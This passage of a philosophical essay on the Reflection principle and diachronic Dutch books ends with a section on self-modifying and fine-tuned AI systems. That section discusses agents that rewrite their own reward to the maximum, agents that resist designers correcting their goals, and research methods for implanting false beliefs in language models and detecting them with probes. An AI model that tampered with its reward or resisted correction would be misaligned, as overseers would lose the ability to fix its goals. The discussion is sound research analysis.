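The bookmaker gains 7.5 cents in every case. If L is true, he has bought a ticket for 65 cents and sold an identical one for 80. Bet 2 spreads that 15-cent margin evenly between the cases where L is true and those where it is false. In Briggs's general version, the profit is d(r − n), where n is the agent's present credence in A given that her later credence in A will be r, and d is the probability that it will be r. If n is greater than r, the bookmaker takes the other side of each bet. The difference r − n equals D_r, the expected overshoot in Distorted Reflection, so the forecaster loses that amount multiplied by d.

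The forecaster accepts the first two bets herself, but given L, there is a one in four chance that a modified self will accept the third. By the forecaster's present credences, an unmodified buyer pays a fair price, but a modified buyer pays 80 cents for a ticket worth 20. The average overpayment is 0.25 × 60 = 15 cents, which is the bookmaker's margin. She loses the same 7.5 cents even if nobody modifies her, because she set her price for bet 1 while modification was still possible.

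David Lewis had already used bets of this form to defend conditionalization, with a piece of evidence in place of L. Defenders of conditionalization who dismiss the betting argument for Reflection therefore need to explain why the same objection doesn't defeat their own betting argument.

### Refusing the early bets

The forecaster could look ahead, see that the three bets together will cost her 7.5 cents, and turn down the first two. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher argue that an agent will foresee a book of this kind and so avoid it. Briggs finds Brian Skyrms's 1993 reply compelling.

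Levi and Maher's suggestion that the agent would refuse at the start is better than the idea that she would stop halfway. Van Fraassen considers the latter idea in the case of a boy called Pierino, who thinks one block is worth three marbles but knows that in a year he will think one marble is worth three blocks. Pierino can swap three marbles for a block today and buy them back next year for nine blocks, which leaves him eight blocks worse off. The objection that he would refuse the second trade contradicts the story, in which he is sure that he will find it acceptable. An agent who refuses at the start avoids this contradiction.

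Refusing at the start helps only if it also prevents the later bet. Suppose the bookmaker will offer tomorrow's ticket to the forecaster's later self if L is true, whatever she does tonight. If she turns down tonight's bets, her expected loss from her later self's purchase is 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 cents, though she might lose 80 cents or gain 20. If she accepts tonight's bets, she will lose exactly 7.5 cents. Her expected loss is the same either way, so if the bookmaker adds a cent to tonight's offer, she should take it. She then knowingly accepts a certain loss because tonight's bets insure her against what her later self may do with her money. It would be strange to take this as evidence that her present credences are defective.

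### Two selves and two people

Suppose the forecaster assigns rain tonight a probability of 0.65 and her neighbour assigns it 0.8. The bookmaker can buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains from her for 65 cents, sell an identical one to the neighbour for 80, and keep 15 cents whether or not it rains. We wouldn't conclude that either of them is irrational, or that they ought to settle their disagreement before trading with him.

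David Christensen, who invented the LSQ example, takes a similar view of one person at two times. According to Briggs, he thinks that a set of bets offered all at once can reveal inconsistent beliefs, which are a fault. Bets spread over time show at most that someone's earlier beliefs are inconsistent with her later ones, which he thinks is no more wrong than two people disagreeing. On this view, a forecaster and her modified self have no duty to agree, and neither is at fault if someone exploits their disagreement to win money from them.

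Hedden describes the bets as a Prisoner's Dilemma between a person's earlier and later selves. In the usual version, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had. In the forecaster's case, suppose L is true and the bookmaker adds a penny each time to make the bets attractive. Tonight's self thinks that tomorrow's self will pay 80 cents for a ticket worth 65. Tomorrow's self thinks that the first two bets were the mistake, since by her credences they are worth −7.5 cents. Each would rather the other refused, but each has reason to accept her own bets, and together they lose money.

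Two prisoners can end up this way without either being irrational. Hedden argues that the betting argument begs the question if it assumes that the case of two selves of one person must be different. He considers the objection that prisoners don't care about each other, whereas people usually care about their future selves. He replies that the selves can have exactly the same interests and still disagree about which bets will serve them.

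Briggs thinks that a person's selves at different times should agree more than strangers do. People reason and plan over time, which would be hard if their later selves might abandon their conclusions for no reason. An agent may change her mind, but she shouldn't adopt a policy of changing it in ways that make no sense to her now. Briggs thinks conditionalization rules out such policies while still letting people learn.

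This is a good reason not to treat one's own later opinions as a stranger's, but it concerns policies that an agent adopts. The forecaster has no policy of multiplying her odds by 16; somebody may do it to her while she sleeps. A concern for planning gives her reason to guard her instrument and her money, and perhaps to avoid the tamperer, but no reason to think that his changes will make her a better judge of rain.

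### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt in order to keep the betting argument for conditionalization while rejecting the one for Reflection. Briggs counts someone who believes both that it will rain and that it won't as incoherent, because those beliefs can't both be true. Someone who merely believes that she holds this contradictory pair of beliefs has what Briggs calls self-doubt. She may be mistaken about herself, but what she believes is possible, because people do sometimes contradict themselves.

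A sure loss can come from either incoherence or self-doubt, so Briggs proposes a further test, which is to work out what the bets the agent actually accepts would pay in other possible situations, including some where she would have had different credences and accepted different bets. If those bets lose in every such situation, they reveal incoherence.

Suppose the forecaster's later credence is 0.2. She has then made only bets 1 and 2, and she loses 7.5 cents. If her later credence had been 0.8 and the weather had stayed dry, those two bets would have won 65 + 7.5 = 72.5 cents. She would also have made bet 3 in that situation, but the test counts only the bets she actually made. Since those bets win in at least one possible situation, they show only self-doubt.

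The result is different for someone who violates conditionalization. Here Briggs follows Lewis in assuming that the agent can't be wrong about her evidence, and considers only situations in which this evidence is true. If the forecaster learns that the signal is negative, situations with a positive signal no longer count. The bets lose in every remaining situation, so violating conditionalization counts as incoherent.

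Briggs constructs a similar book of bets, all made at once, against someone who only suspects that her present credences break the rules of probability, so timing doesn't make the difference. Briggs also denies that self-doubt is always a fault. A person who may be drugged, or who decides that a magician's information is worth some overconfidence, should expect to become incoherent. On this account, the forecaster loses because she views her prospects accurately.

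Mahtani, who devised The Mug, objects in *Diachronic Dutch Books* (2012) that Briggs's test gives the wrong answer if agents know their own credences. Suppose the forecaster's later self will always know whether her credence in rain is 0.8. If it is 0.2, she has evidence that it isn't 0.8, so the test must ignore every situation in which it is 0.8. That excludes the situation in which her bets won 72.5 cents. Her bets lose in every remaining situation, so the test classifies her as incoherent.

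Mahtani uses the spaghetti dinner to show that expecting to know your own credence tomorrow can't make you incoherent if you were coherent without that expectation. Suppose you suspect that by tomorrow you may have forgotten the meal. Now add that someone will offer you a bet on the matter tomorrow, and you will learn your credence from your response. This addition doesn't make you incoherent.

In correspondence with Mahtani, Briggs accepted the result and counted such agents as incoherent. Briggs argued that someone who might, for all she knows, fail to conditionalize isn't really a conditionalizer, even if she succeeds by luck. Mahtani thinks this asks too much. Suppose a reliable chess master tells you that one of two players can force checkmate in two moves. You quickly and correctly work out which player it is, but you aren't quite certain that you have reasoned well. For all you know,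 you might have failed to conditionalize, but it would be unreasonable to call you incoherent. Doing so would also undermine Briggs's distinction between failing to conditionalize and suspecting that one will fail.

Mahtani concludes that the betting arguments for conditionalization and Reflection either both succeed or both fail. Her objection is especially serious for an agent who expects to be modified. A modified self could know its own credences perfectly, but that would give the original no additional reason to agree with them.

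### What the bookmaker has to know

Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, distinguishes the two arguments differently. The Dutch book against Reflection works only if the bookmaker can always tell whether L is true. Suppose the forecaster's later credence is 0.8 and the weather stays dry, but the bookmaker misjudges her credence and never offers bet 3. She then wins 72.5 cents, the same amount as in Briggs's test, except that here she might actually receive the money.

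A defender of the argument could say that the bookmaker is entitled to know whatever the agent knows, and that the agent surely knows her own credence. Rescorla denies the second claim. Nobody can distinguish a credence of exactly 0.8 from one that differs in the fourteenth decimal place. People also make larger mistakes about their credences. For example, a defence attorney who is privately almost sure that his client is guilty might convince himself that he has serious doubts.

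The Dutch book argument for conditionalization avoids this difficulty. Lewis's version requires the agent and the bookmaker to learn the truth, but Rescorla describes one that works even if they both become certain of the same falsehood. Anyone who updates by a different rule can still face a sure loss, but someone who obeys the probability rules and conditionalizes on whatever she becomes certain of can't, whether or not she satisfies Reflection. For example, suppose the forecaster becomes certain that her credence in rain is 0.8 and conditionalizes on that. Her actual credence in rain will then be 0.65, so she will be wrong about her own credence and will refuse to buy the ticket for 80 cents.

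Rescorla admits this is an unusual way to learn, though his result also covers more ordinary cases. He allows that there may be a good betting argument for Reflection if it applies only to agents who can rule out any mistake about their later credences. This doesn't trouble him, because he doubts any such agents exist.

This is a fair objection to the claim that she is *sure* to lose, but it doesn't do much to explain why the forecaster is reasonable. If the bookmaker misses one case of L in a hundred and makes no other mistake, she should still expect to lose about 7.4 cents on average. Even if he never makes a mistake, she should still give rain a probability of 0.65. That figure is right because of the possibility of tampering, which doesn't depend on how well anyone can read her mind.

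Rescorla's theorem also doesn't protect an agent if someone is certain to change her prior, because she won't be conditionalizing on her original credences. A bookmaker can exploit the forecaster who knows that someone will multiply her odds on rain by 4, if he knows it too. He bases his bets on the signal. Tonight he buys a ticket on rain from her for 80 cents, with the sale cancelled if the signal is negative. If it is positive, he sells a ticket on rain to her modified self for 94 cents. With a side bet on the signal to spread his profit, he gains about 7 cents in every case, without having to find out anyone's credence tomorrow. Rescorla leaves open whether vulnerability to this kind of book shows irrationality. In this case it seems not to, since there is nothing wrong with the forecaster's present opinions and she can't control what her later self will think.

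### Ulysses and the duty to manage one's opinions

Van Fraassen had stopped relying on betting arguments by 1995. He thought they rest on a model of decision-making that may be too simple, and that a discussion of belief shouldn't have to take on that model's problems. His new case for Reflection depends on what people do when they express an opinion. Green and Hitchcock's *Reflections on Reflection* (1994) calls his view voluntarism and defines it as the claim that someone who reports her own subjective probability is making a commitment. The alternative, descriptivism, holds that she is only describing herself.

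Van Fraassen illustrates the difference with a marriage proposal. Suppose the answer is "I fully intend to marry you", followed by the remark that 78 per cent of such intentions lead to marriage. You might believe every word and still feel that something is wrong, because the speaker is predicting her own behaviour when you wanted her to commit to it.

He thinks the same thing can go wrong with beliefs. He imagines a scientist whose team discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe in materialism, roughly the view that everything is physical. The scientist isn't a materialist, but she has also learned that her own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. It seems she should predict that she will become a materialist without taking this as a reason to be one now, which would violate Reflection. Van Fraassen thinks she should instead reply that, now that she has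 been warned, she will take care to change her mind only for good reasons.

This needn't be wishful thinking. People with chilblains can sometimes predict rain from the pain. If their condition gets worse, they learn to wait for a stronger pain before expecting rain. Similarly, the scientist may come to feel more sympathetic to materialism without treating that feeling as her considered opinion.

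The deficiency might also be too strong for her to resist. In that case, van Fraassen says, she will be at the mercy of impulses, and what she does will be a "sad parody" of forming beliefs. Reflection then makes no demand, because she won't have opinions of her own to defer to. Anyone who offers a counterexample to Reflection therefore faces a dilemma, because either the later self is in control, and the present self should commit herself to reasoning well, or the later self isn't in control and has no genuine opinions.

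Ulysses falls on the second side. If we tell him that the sirens' song will make him want to steer for the rocks, he can insist that he will prove us wrong, give up trying to manage his opinions rationally, or conclude that he won't have a real opinion while the song lasts. He has his crew tie him to the mast, so he evidently doesn't expect to be in control. He can therefore choose the third response and still satisfy Reflection.

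The forecaster's modified self fits neither side of the dilemma. That later self will be calm, read her instrument correctly and conditionalize without error, so it is hard to deny that she will have opinions. But the forecaster can't honestly promise that her later self will reason from the right prior, because she can't stop anyone from changing that prior while she sleeps.

She might be able to correct her future credences, as the people with chilblains do. Suppose she resolves tonight that if she finds tomorrow that her credence in rain is 0.8, she will lower it to 0.65, and if she finds that it is 0.985, she will lower it to 0.8. If she keeps to this plan, Reflection will hold for the corrected credences. She will also refuse to pay 80 cents for the ticket, so the bookmaker's scheme will fail.

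The plan depends on tomorrow's self recognizing the resolution as her own and carrying it out. A self with an altered prior might still do both. A more thoroughly modified self might remember making the resolution but see no reason to keep it, and a duplicate might regard it as somebody else's promise. If Reflection rests on commitment, then it seems to matter whether the later self is the same person, or at least whether she takes responsibility for the earlier self's commitments.

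Van Fraassen is also stricter than Maher about changes that people choose. Maher imagines an offer of eternal bliss in exchange for being certain that pigs can fly. Van Fraassen regards accepting it as an abdication of reason, comparable to setting aside moral integrity for profit. He allows that people don't put rational belief above everything else, and that this is often forgivable. On his view, an agent who volunteers for a distorting modification for some benefit may be making an understandable choice, but she can't claim to be managing her opinions rationally.

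### Endorsing a future self

Beardman (2013), in *A Non-factualist defense of the Reflection principle*, agrees with the consensus that less-than-ideal agents needn't treat their future selves as authorities. But she argues that this misses the point of Reflection, which she takes to be about what it means to avow a belief, not reasons for holding one. On this reading, Reflection limits how a person can endorse her future self as a believer.

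This suggests the forecaster can predict that the modified self will give rain 0.8, just as she might predict a colleague's opinion, without endorsing that self's judgment. If she did endorse that judgment, her refusal to give rain 0.8 on the supposition that the modified self will do so would be hard to understand, because she would be rejecting the result of a judgment she endorses.

But endorsement can be partial. The forecaster trusts her later self to read the instrument and remember today, and distrusts only that self's prior. She can't fully endorse such a self, but she can't work out from that fact alone that the right credence is 0.65.

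Simon Evnine claims that persons must know that their beliefs generally improve, which ties something like Reflection to personhood. But if the modified self is a person too, she will also think that her beliefs have generally improved, and unless she learns of the tampering, she will probably count last night's change as an improvement. The same confidence that inclines the original to trust her future beliefs will incline the modified self to dismiss the original's opinion as out of date.

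### If identity doesn't matter

Hedden thinks none of this should depend on personal identity. In his example, a machine in New York scans and destroys the body of a person called Pre and makes two exact duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre survives as one of them, both, or neither. If Pre learns beforehand what Lefty and Righty will each believe about the interpretation of quantum mechanics, she may have good reason to revise her own view, but she doesn't have to work out a theory of personal identity first.

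Hedden thinks that even a Reflection principle with exceptions for irrationality and lost evidence gets this wrong. It requires Pre to defer to Lefty if they are the same person, but not otherwise. Conditionalization has a similar problem. It requires Lefty to update Pre's credences if she is Pre, but allows her to start from any reasonable prior if she is a new person. A copy with a doctored but still reasonable prior would therefore be at fault if she is the original forecaster and blameless if she isn't, even though her evidence and thoughts are the same in either case.

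One could try to replace identity with psychological continuity, which also holds between Pre and each of her duplicates. Hedden objects that continuity comes in degrees, and it isn't clear how an updating rule could take account of them. It is also unclear, Hedden argues, why continuity should matter to what someone ought to believe, unless it happens to be evidence about the question at hand. Both objections bear on the view that an agent should defer to slightly modified copies and ignore heavily modified ones.

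Hedden therefore replaces Reflection with deference to experts. An agent should defer to anyone she takes to be rational and better informed, provided they share her priors, whether that is her future self, her past self or somebody else. An unmodified duplicate who has read the instrument qualifies even if she is a different person, but the forecaster's own later self doesn't if someone has changed her prior. The Mug shows that this principle still needs a condition on how the agent picks out the expert.

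Anyone who holds this view has to explain why it seems irrational for one person to keep changing her mind. Hedden describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics every few hours without learning anything. He contrasts Frank with the physicists at a conference, who hold just as many different views and may all be rational. If identity makes no difference, it isn't obvious what Frank does wrong.

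Hedden's explanation is that the physicists have different evidence, whereas Frank's evidence stays the same all day. He holds that any body of evidence supports exactly one state of opinion, so at most one of Frank's views can be right. He thinks there is one rational prior, and that at each moment a person should have the credences it supports given her total evidence at that moment. Her beliefs will then stay the same as long as her evidence does, without a separate rule requiring her to agree with her earlier self.

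On this view, a copy whose prior someone has changed from the rational one should still give rain whatever credence her evidence supports, whoever she is and however natural her new prior feels. A copy who has only lost a memory can be fully rational, but because she is less well informed, the original shouldn't defer to her. The view also implies that tampering could make a copy more rational by replacing a bad prior with the correct one, in which case the original would be the irrational one.

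The idea of a single rational prior is controversial, and Hedden accepts that no one has found a formula for it. He also offers a version of his view for people who think reasonable priors can differ, for example because there is more than one reasonable way to weigh simplicity against explanatory power. On this version, an agent should adopt the whole range of reasonable priors. Suppose all priors for rain from 0.5 to 0.8 are equally reasonable. An original at 0.5 and a copy at 0.8 should then both adopt that range. After a positive signal, the range would run from 0.8 to about 0.94, and after a negative one, from 0.2 to 0.5.

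Hedden's rule doesn't settle every case for someone who thinks it is reasonable to pick one prior and keep it. The original and the copy may have the same evidence and reason equally well, but from different priors. Because of that difference, the rule doesn't require either to defer to the other. Neither is irrational, so the original may have no mistake to correct.

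## What do self-modifying and retrained AI systems add?

Modified copies of computer programs are ordinary. Engineers can copy a program, change the copy and run both side by side, and a program with access to its own code could do the same to itself. Theorists have asked when such a program should trust its later versions. More recently, researchers have given language models false beliefs and measured how the altered models answer.

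### A program that goes on thinking

Suppose a program has to estimate the probability that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, but hasn't had time to compute the digit. Under the ordinary rules of probability, a statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. Every mathematical truth is implied by 1 + 1 = 2, which is certain, so a fully coherent agent would already be certain of the digit. Real programs, like real people, revise their estimates by reasoning, and they need a probability to use in the meantime.

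*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that revises its probabilities for the sentences of a mathematical language as a slow theorem prover supplies new theorems each day. The paper treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. A logical inductor is a sequence of such prices, P_1, P_2, P_3 and so on, against which no efficiently computable trading strategy with a limited budget can make unlimited profits. This condition relaxes the one behind Dutch book arguments by allowing limited losses.

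In the long run, logical inductors satisfy the averaged form of Reflection. Suppose a program can efficiently write out a list of sentences φ_n, one for each day n, and let f(n) be some day later than n. On day n, the inductor assigns φ_n the probability P_n(φ_n). As n grows, the gap between P_n(φ_n) and the probability the inductor expects, on day n, to assign φ_n on day f(n) shrinks to zero.

A program's current probability can match its expected later probability without the program trusting its later opinion. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the same work, describes a program that gives a sentence probability 0.5 today. It expects to have time to work out the answer, and then to give the sentence 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. Its expected later probability is therefore 0.5, the same as today's, even though its later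 opinion is certain to be wrong. The case of the hypnotist who tosses a coin also passed this test, but there the forecaster had a chance of being nearly right.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger theorem, called Self-Trust:

E_n[1(φ_n) × Ind(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p_n)] ≳ p_n × E_n[Ind(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p_n)].

Here E_n is the program's expectation on day n, p_n is a threshold, and 1(φ_n) is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Ind works like a dimmer switch. It is 0 if the later probability is below the threshold and 1 if it is clearly above, with a short slope in between. The sign ≳ means "at least as large as, apart from an error that vanishes as n grows". Dividing by the expectation on the right gives, roughly,

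Cr0(A | Cr1(A) > p) ≥ p.

If the program supposes that it will later be more than 95 per cent confident of a sentence, it should be at least 95 per cent confident of the sentence under that supposition, even if it currently thinks the sentence is unlikely.

This differs from Reflection in three ways. It sets a threshold instead of an exact value, much like one half of the test that Dorst and colleagues use for deference. It holds only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues warn that their algorithm may take a very long time to get there. Finally, the program can consult its later probability only through a gradual cutoff, never exactly.

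The blurring is needed because some sentences are about the program itself. Let A be the sentence "on day f(n), the program will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". Given that its later probability will be exactly 0.5, A is false, so the program should now give A a probability of about 0, but Reflection requires 0.5. Given only that its later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, the program can't determine whether it will be below 0.5, so it gives A a probability of roughly 0.5. The exact formula therefore fails even for a program that nobody has modified. The later program lacks exact information about its own probability, which would settle whether A was true. Briggs avoided this problem by assuming perfect introspection, but a logical inductor's beliefs about its current probabilities are accurate only to within a margin that shrinks over time.

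### Why the theorem doesn't cover an altered program

In the Self-Trust theorem, P_n and P_f(n) belong to the same sequence, and the later probability is what the *same* algorithm will output after more days of computing. If a technician replaces the program tonight with another program, Q, the theorem still describes what the old algorithm would have output, but the machine no longer runs that algorithm.

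Condition (i) of Qualified Reflection roughly corresponds to the algorithm staying the same from day to day, so that the program will respond to new theorems as it was always going to. Swapping in Q breaks this condition. Condition (ii) roughly corresponds to the theorem prover supplying only real theorems, so that what the program learns is true. It would fail if the program were fed a fake theorem.

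The original can still form opinions about Q, because logical inductors learn to predict the behaviour of other programs, including ones that take far too long to run. If it has seen Q's record, it can use the record to correct Q's opinions. But the Self-Trust theorem doesn't justify trusting Q from the start.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the program's probabilities will be reliable on any particular day. Somebody could overwrite them on day 100, and the theorem's long-run guarantee would not help anyone who had to rely on them that day.

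### Trusting a successor one can't predict

The theorem belongs to a wider body of work on Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarizes a paper on the idea by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. An agent can't predict in detail what a smarter successor will do, because if it could, it would already be as smart as the successor. It therefore has to judge the successor in abstract terms. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the aim as trusting that a future self will apply its intelligence to your goals, even though you can't foresee exactly what it will do.

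The forecaster who was going to learn to read satellite images couldn't tell beforehand what conclusion each image would support. An agent facing a smarter successor has the same problem with almost everything. Fallenstein and Soares therefore argue that standard expected utility theory can't represent this situation, and they review models in which agents use formal proofs to reason about their successors.

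Those models run into what *Embedded Agency* calls the Löbian obstacle. A program is inconsistent if it trusts its later proofs on the grounds that whatever it can prove is true, although that assumption seems natural. The assumption implies that if the program can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. The program can also prove that 0 is not 1, so it can conclude that it will never prove 0 = 1, which amounts to proving that its own reasoning is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of sufficient strength can prove this about itself.

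Trusting a later self without grounds leads to a different failure, the procrastination paradox. Suppose a program has to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. Each day it can reason that its later self will press the button, so it doesn't need to do so today. If it has no grounds for that trust, it can put the task off forever and never press the button.

Logical induction avoids the Löbian obstacle by requiring high probability where earlier models required proof. But it isn't a theory of action, so it doesn't determine when an agent should leave a task to its successor. *Embedded Agency* notes that the results on Vingean reflection covered only limited decision procedures, such as accepting any outcome above a threshold.

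### Changed goals and changed credences

A successor can also want different things. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively stable in some regard if, given the choice, it would build only successors that think as it does in that regard. An agent may be stable in only some regards, since it might insist on keeping its goals but welcome a successor with better-informed credences. Stability isn't evidence that an agent's goals or credences are good. A program that cares only about making paperclips will want its successors to care only about paperclips, and a forecaster with a hopeless prior may find every other prior unreasonable.

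*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would choose to change itself. In its model, each action does something in the world and also picks the policy or the utility function the agent will have at the next step. The utility function scores each step from 0 to 1, and later steps count for less.

Everitt and colleagues' running example is a program that plays chess for reward and discovers a command that would set its score to 1 forever. A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then, so it enters the command. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, no future can be worth more than 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, and the command guarantees that maximum. An "ignorant" agent judges by its present utility function but predicts its behaviour as if altering itself would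 make no difference. It is therefore indifferent to entering the command and might damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also judges by its present utility function, but it correctly predicts that its altered self would stop trying to win, so it leaves the command alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy a realistic agent changes to will still act optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise.

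However, a realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct a mistake in its goals, and it may turn itself into an agent that no longer learns or explores. Keeping its goals also doesn't guarantee success. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) derives a kind of drift in which a system's true performance falls because it pursues an imperfect measure of its objective, even though its goals stay the same.

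Realistic agents resemble Maher's agents, who judge a coming change of belief by their present credences. Other things being equal, Maher's agents gain nothing from a change that violates Reflection. But Everitt and colleagues model only changes that the agent makes to its own policy or utility function, and they assume that its beliefs about the environment don't depend on these changes. They don't model changes of belief or changes that somebody else makes to the agent.

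So their theorem doesn't settle whether the original should adopt an altered self's opinions. Reflection concerns only credences, while handing over a decision requires trust in both the credences and the goals. The chess program that has set its score to 1 might still be excellent at judging who is winning, so its original could defer to it about that and refuse to let it choose a move. The forecaster whose prior odds on rain were multiplied by 4 still wants what the original wants, but she would place bad bets to get it.

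### Implanting a false belief

A language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Its makers then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller collection of text that they choose. They can choose text that implants a claim they know to be false.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims, mostly using Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. Some claims were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS. Others contradicted basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each claim, they described in detail a world where it was true and had a language model write news articles, textbooks and papers from that world. They then fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For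 comparison, they also tried persuasive instructions placed before each conversation, and a technique that edits the model's internal parameters directly.

The researchers tested whether the model would use a false claim or merely repeat it. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), they asked the fine-tuned model to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Fine-tuned models generally relied on the implanted claims in tasks like these, though less so for the most absurd ones. Instructions also got models to use the claims, but direct editing mostly didn't.

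Under pressure, instructions stopped working, but beliefs implanted by fine-tuning mostly persisted. When Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles, the fine-tuned models gave false answers only slightly less often. Four rounds of debate with another model, which pointed out contradictions, also left most of the implanted beliefs in place. The researchers also implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and letting it reason for longer made almost no difference.

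Van Fraassen's scientist expected a warning to help her resist the effects of her diet. These models also received a warning, though only after the change, and it did little good. Spohn holds that after a change for the worse, the later self should defer to the earlier one. On this evidence, a general warning often won't make it do so. Slocum and colleagues leave open how far this extends to more capable models, although they found some signs that the technique works better on larger ones.

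### Which condition fails?

A belief implanted by fine-tuning is the closest real counterpart to LSQ, the drug that makes people sure they can fly. If the fine-tuned model is sure of a falsehood but otherwise reasons as before, condition (ii) fails, because it requires certainty that whatever one becomes sure of will be true.

One could also describe the training documents as evidence. On this description, the model has correctly learned that 40,000 documents assume a certain oven temperature, but has given that fact far too much weight. If the original model had known that researchers ordered the documents to support a falsehood, it would have given them no weight. Condition (i) therefore fails, as it does for someone who believes whatever the eloquent magician tells her.

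Other experiments bear on condition (i) more directly, because they track changes in a model's *other* beliefs. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* gives the example of a model trained to believe that astronomers discovered a new planet in 2025, which might then become more confident that publishers will update astronomy textbooks in 2026. Suppose the original model's credence in the textbook claim is 0.1, but 0.7 conditional on a new planet. If training only makes the model certain of the planet, its credence in the textbook claim should rise to 0.7. If it rises only to 0.3, the model's conditional credence has changed along with its belief about the planet. A belief that has nothing to do with planets should stay where it was, and if it moves, condition (i) has failed there too.

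The post reports results for two versions of Llama, with about 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. In the smaller model, related beliefs consistently moved in the expected direction, but some unrelated beliefs that should not have changed also moved. In the larger model, unrelated beliefs were more stable, but related beliefs didn't always move much. So neither model behaved quite like an agent that adds one false premise and then conditionalizes. Checking only the direction of change is also a weak test, since the probability of the textbook claim could rise from 0.1 to either 0.3 or 0.7 and pass.

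Training can shift a model's opinions without giving it any factual claims. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes an experiment in which models were trained on conversations where people stated liberal or conservative views. The models' opinions shifted less on questions further from the training topics, but the shifts still affected their behaviour on a separate task that measured gender bias. This looks more like the doctoral programme at William James University than LSQ. Hearing many people state an opinion is at most weak evidence for it, so a large shift would again count against condition (i).

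The method can implant true claims as well as false ones. In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues put 20 of each into the same model by the same procedure. A model might know in advance that its makers will pick one claim at random from such a pool, and that training will leave it 95 per cent confident of that claim, true or not. If it has no other information about the claim, then on the supposition that it will be 0.95 confident, its credence now should be 0.5, so the correction D is 0.45. If it knew that its makers implanted only true claims, its credence should be at least 0.95. The right credence depends on how the makers choose the claims, which the trained model can't tell from its own confidence.

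### Are a model's answers credences?

Reflection relates one credence to another, so it applies to a language model only if the model has credences. The studies above mostly didn't measure credences. Slocum and colleagues had a second model judge whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and discarded ambiguous answers. If 80 per cent of the remaining answers fitted the false claim, it doesn't follow that the model has a credence of 0.8 in it. The model may have been certain of the falsehood when answering eight questions out of ten, and certain of the truth when answering the other two.

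A model sometimes seems to have no single credence in a claim. One model fine-tuned to believe in the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when researchers asked the model to find the errors in a text that stated the law. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check.

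Looking inside the model gives only limited help in telling whether it believes an implanted claim. Slocum and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. The probes usually classified implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But they did the same for beliefs produced by instructions, which the model dropped as soon as anyone challenged them. Probes trained specifically to catch implanted falsehoods caught most of them, but missed every claim about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. Slocum and colleagues also point out that a model may still believe an implanted claim even when a probe can tell it from a real one.

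We have more reason to treat a stated probability as a credence if it stays the same when someone rewords the question, if the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1, and if the model acts accordingly. The oven model might meet these conditions for its claims about baking temperatures, but the gravity model wouldn't meet them for its claims about gravity.

The original can use the copy's answer even if it isn't a credence. A track record is enough to correct the answer, and the correction in Distorted Reflection works for instrument readings as well as opinions.

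None of these experiments tests Reflection directly, because they compare a model before and after training, while Reflection concerns what the earlier model expects of the later one. A researcher could test it by telling the unmodified model how its makers will choose the training documents, then asking how confident it is in a claim, supposing that its successor will be 95 per cent confident in it. With the mixed pool of 40 claims, an answer near 95 per cent would mean that the model was deferring when it shouldn't, and an answer near 50 per cent would mean that it had taken into account how its successor came to believe the claim.
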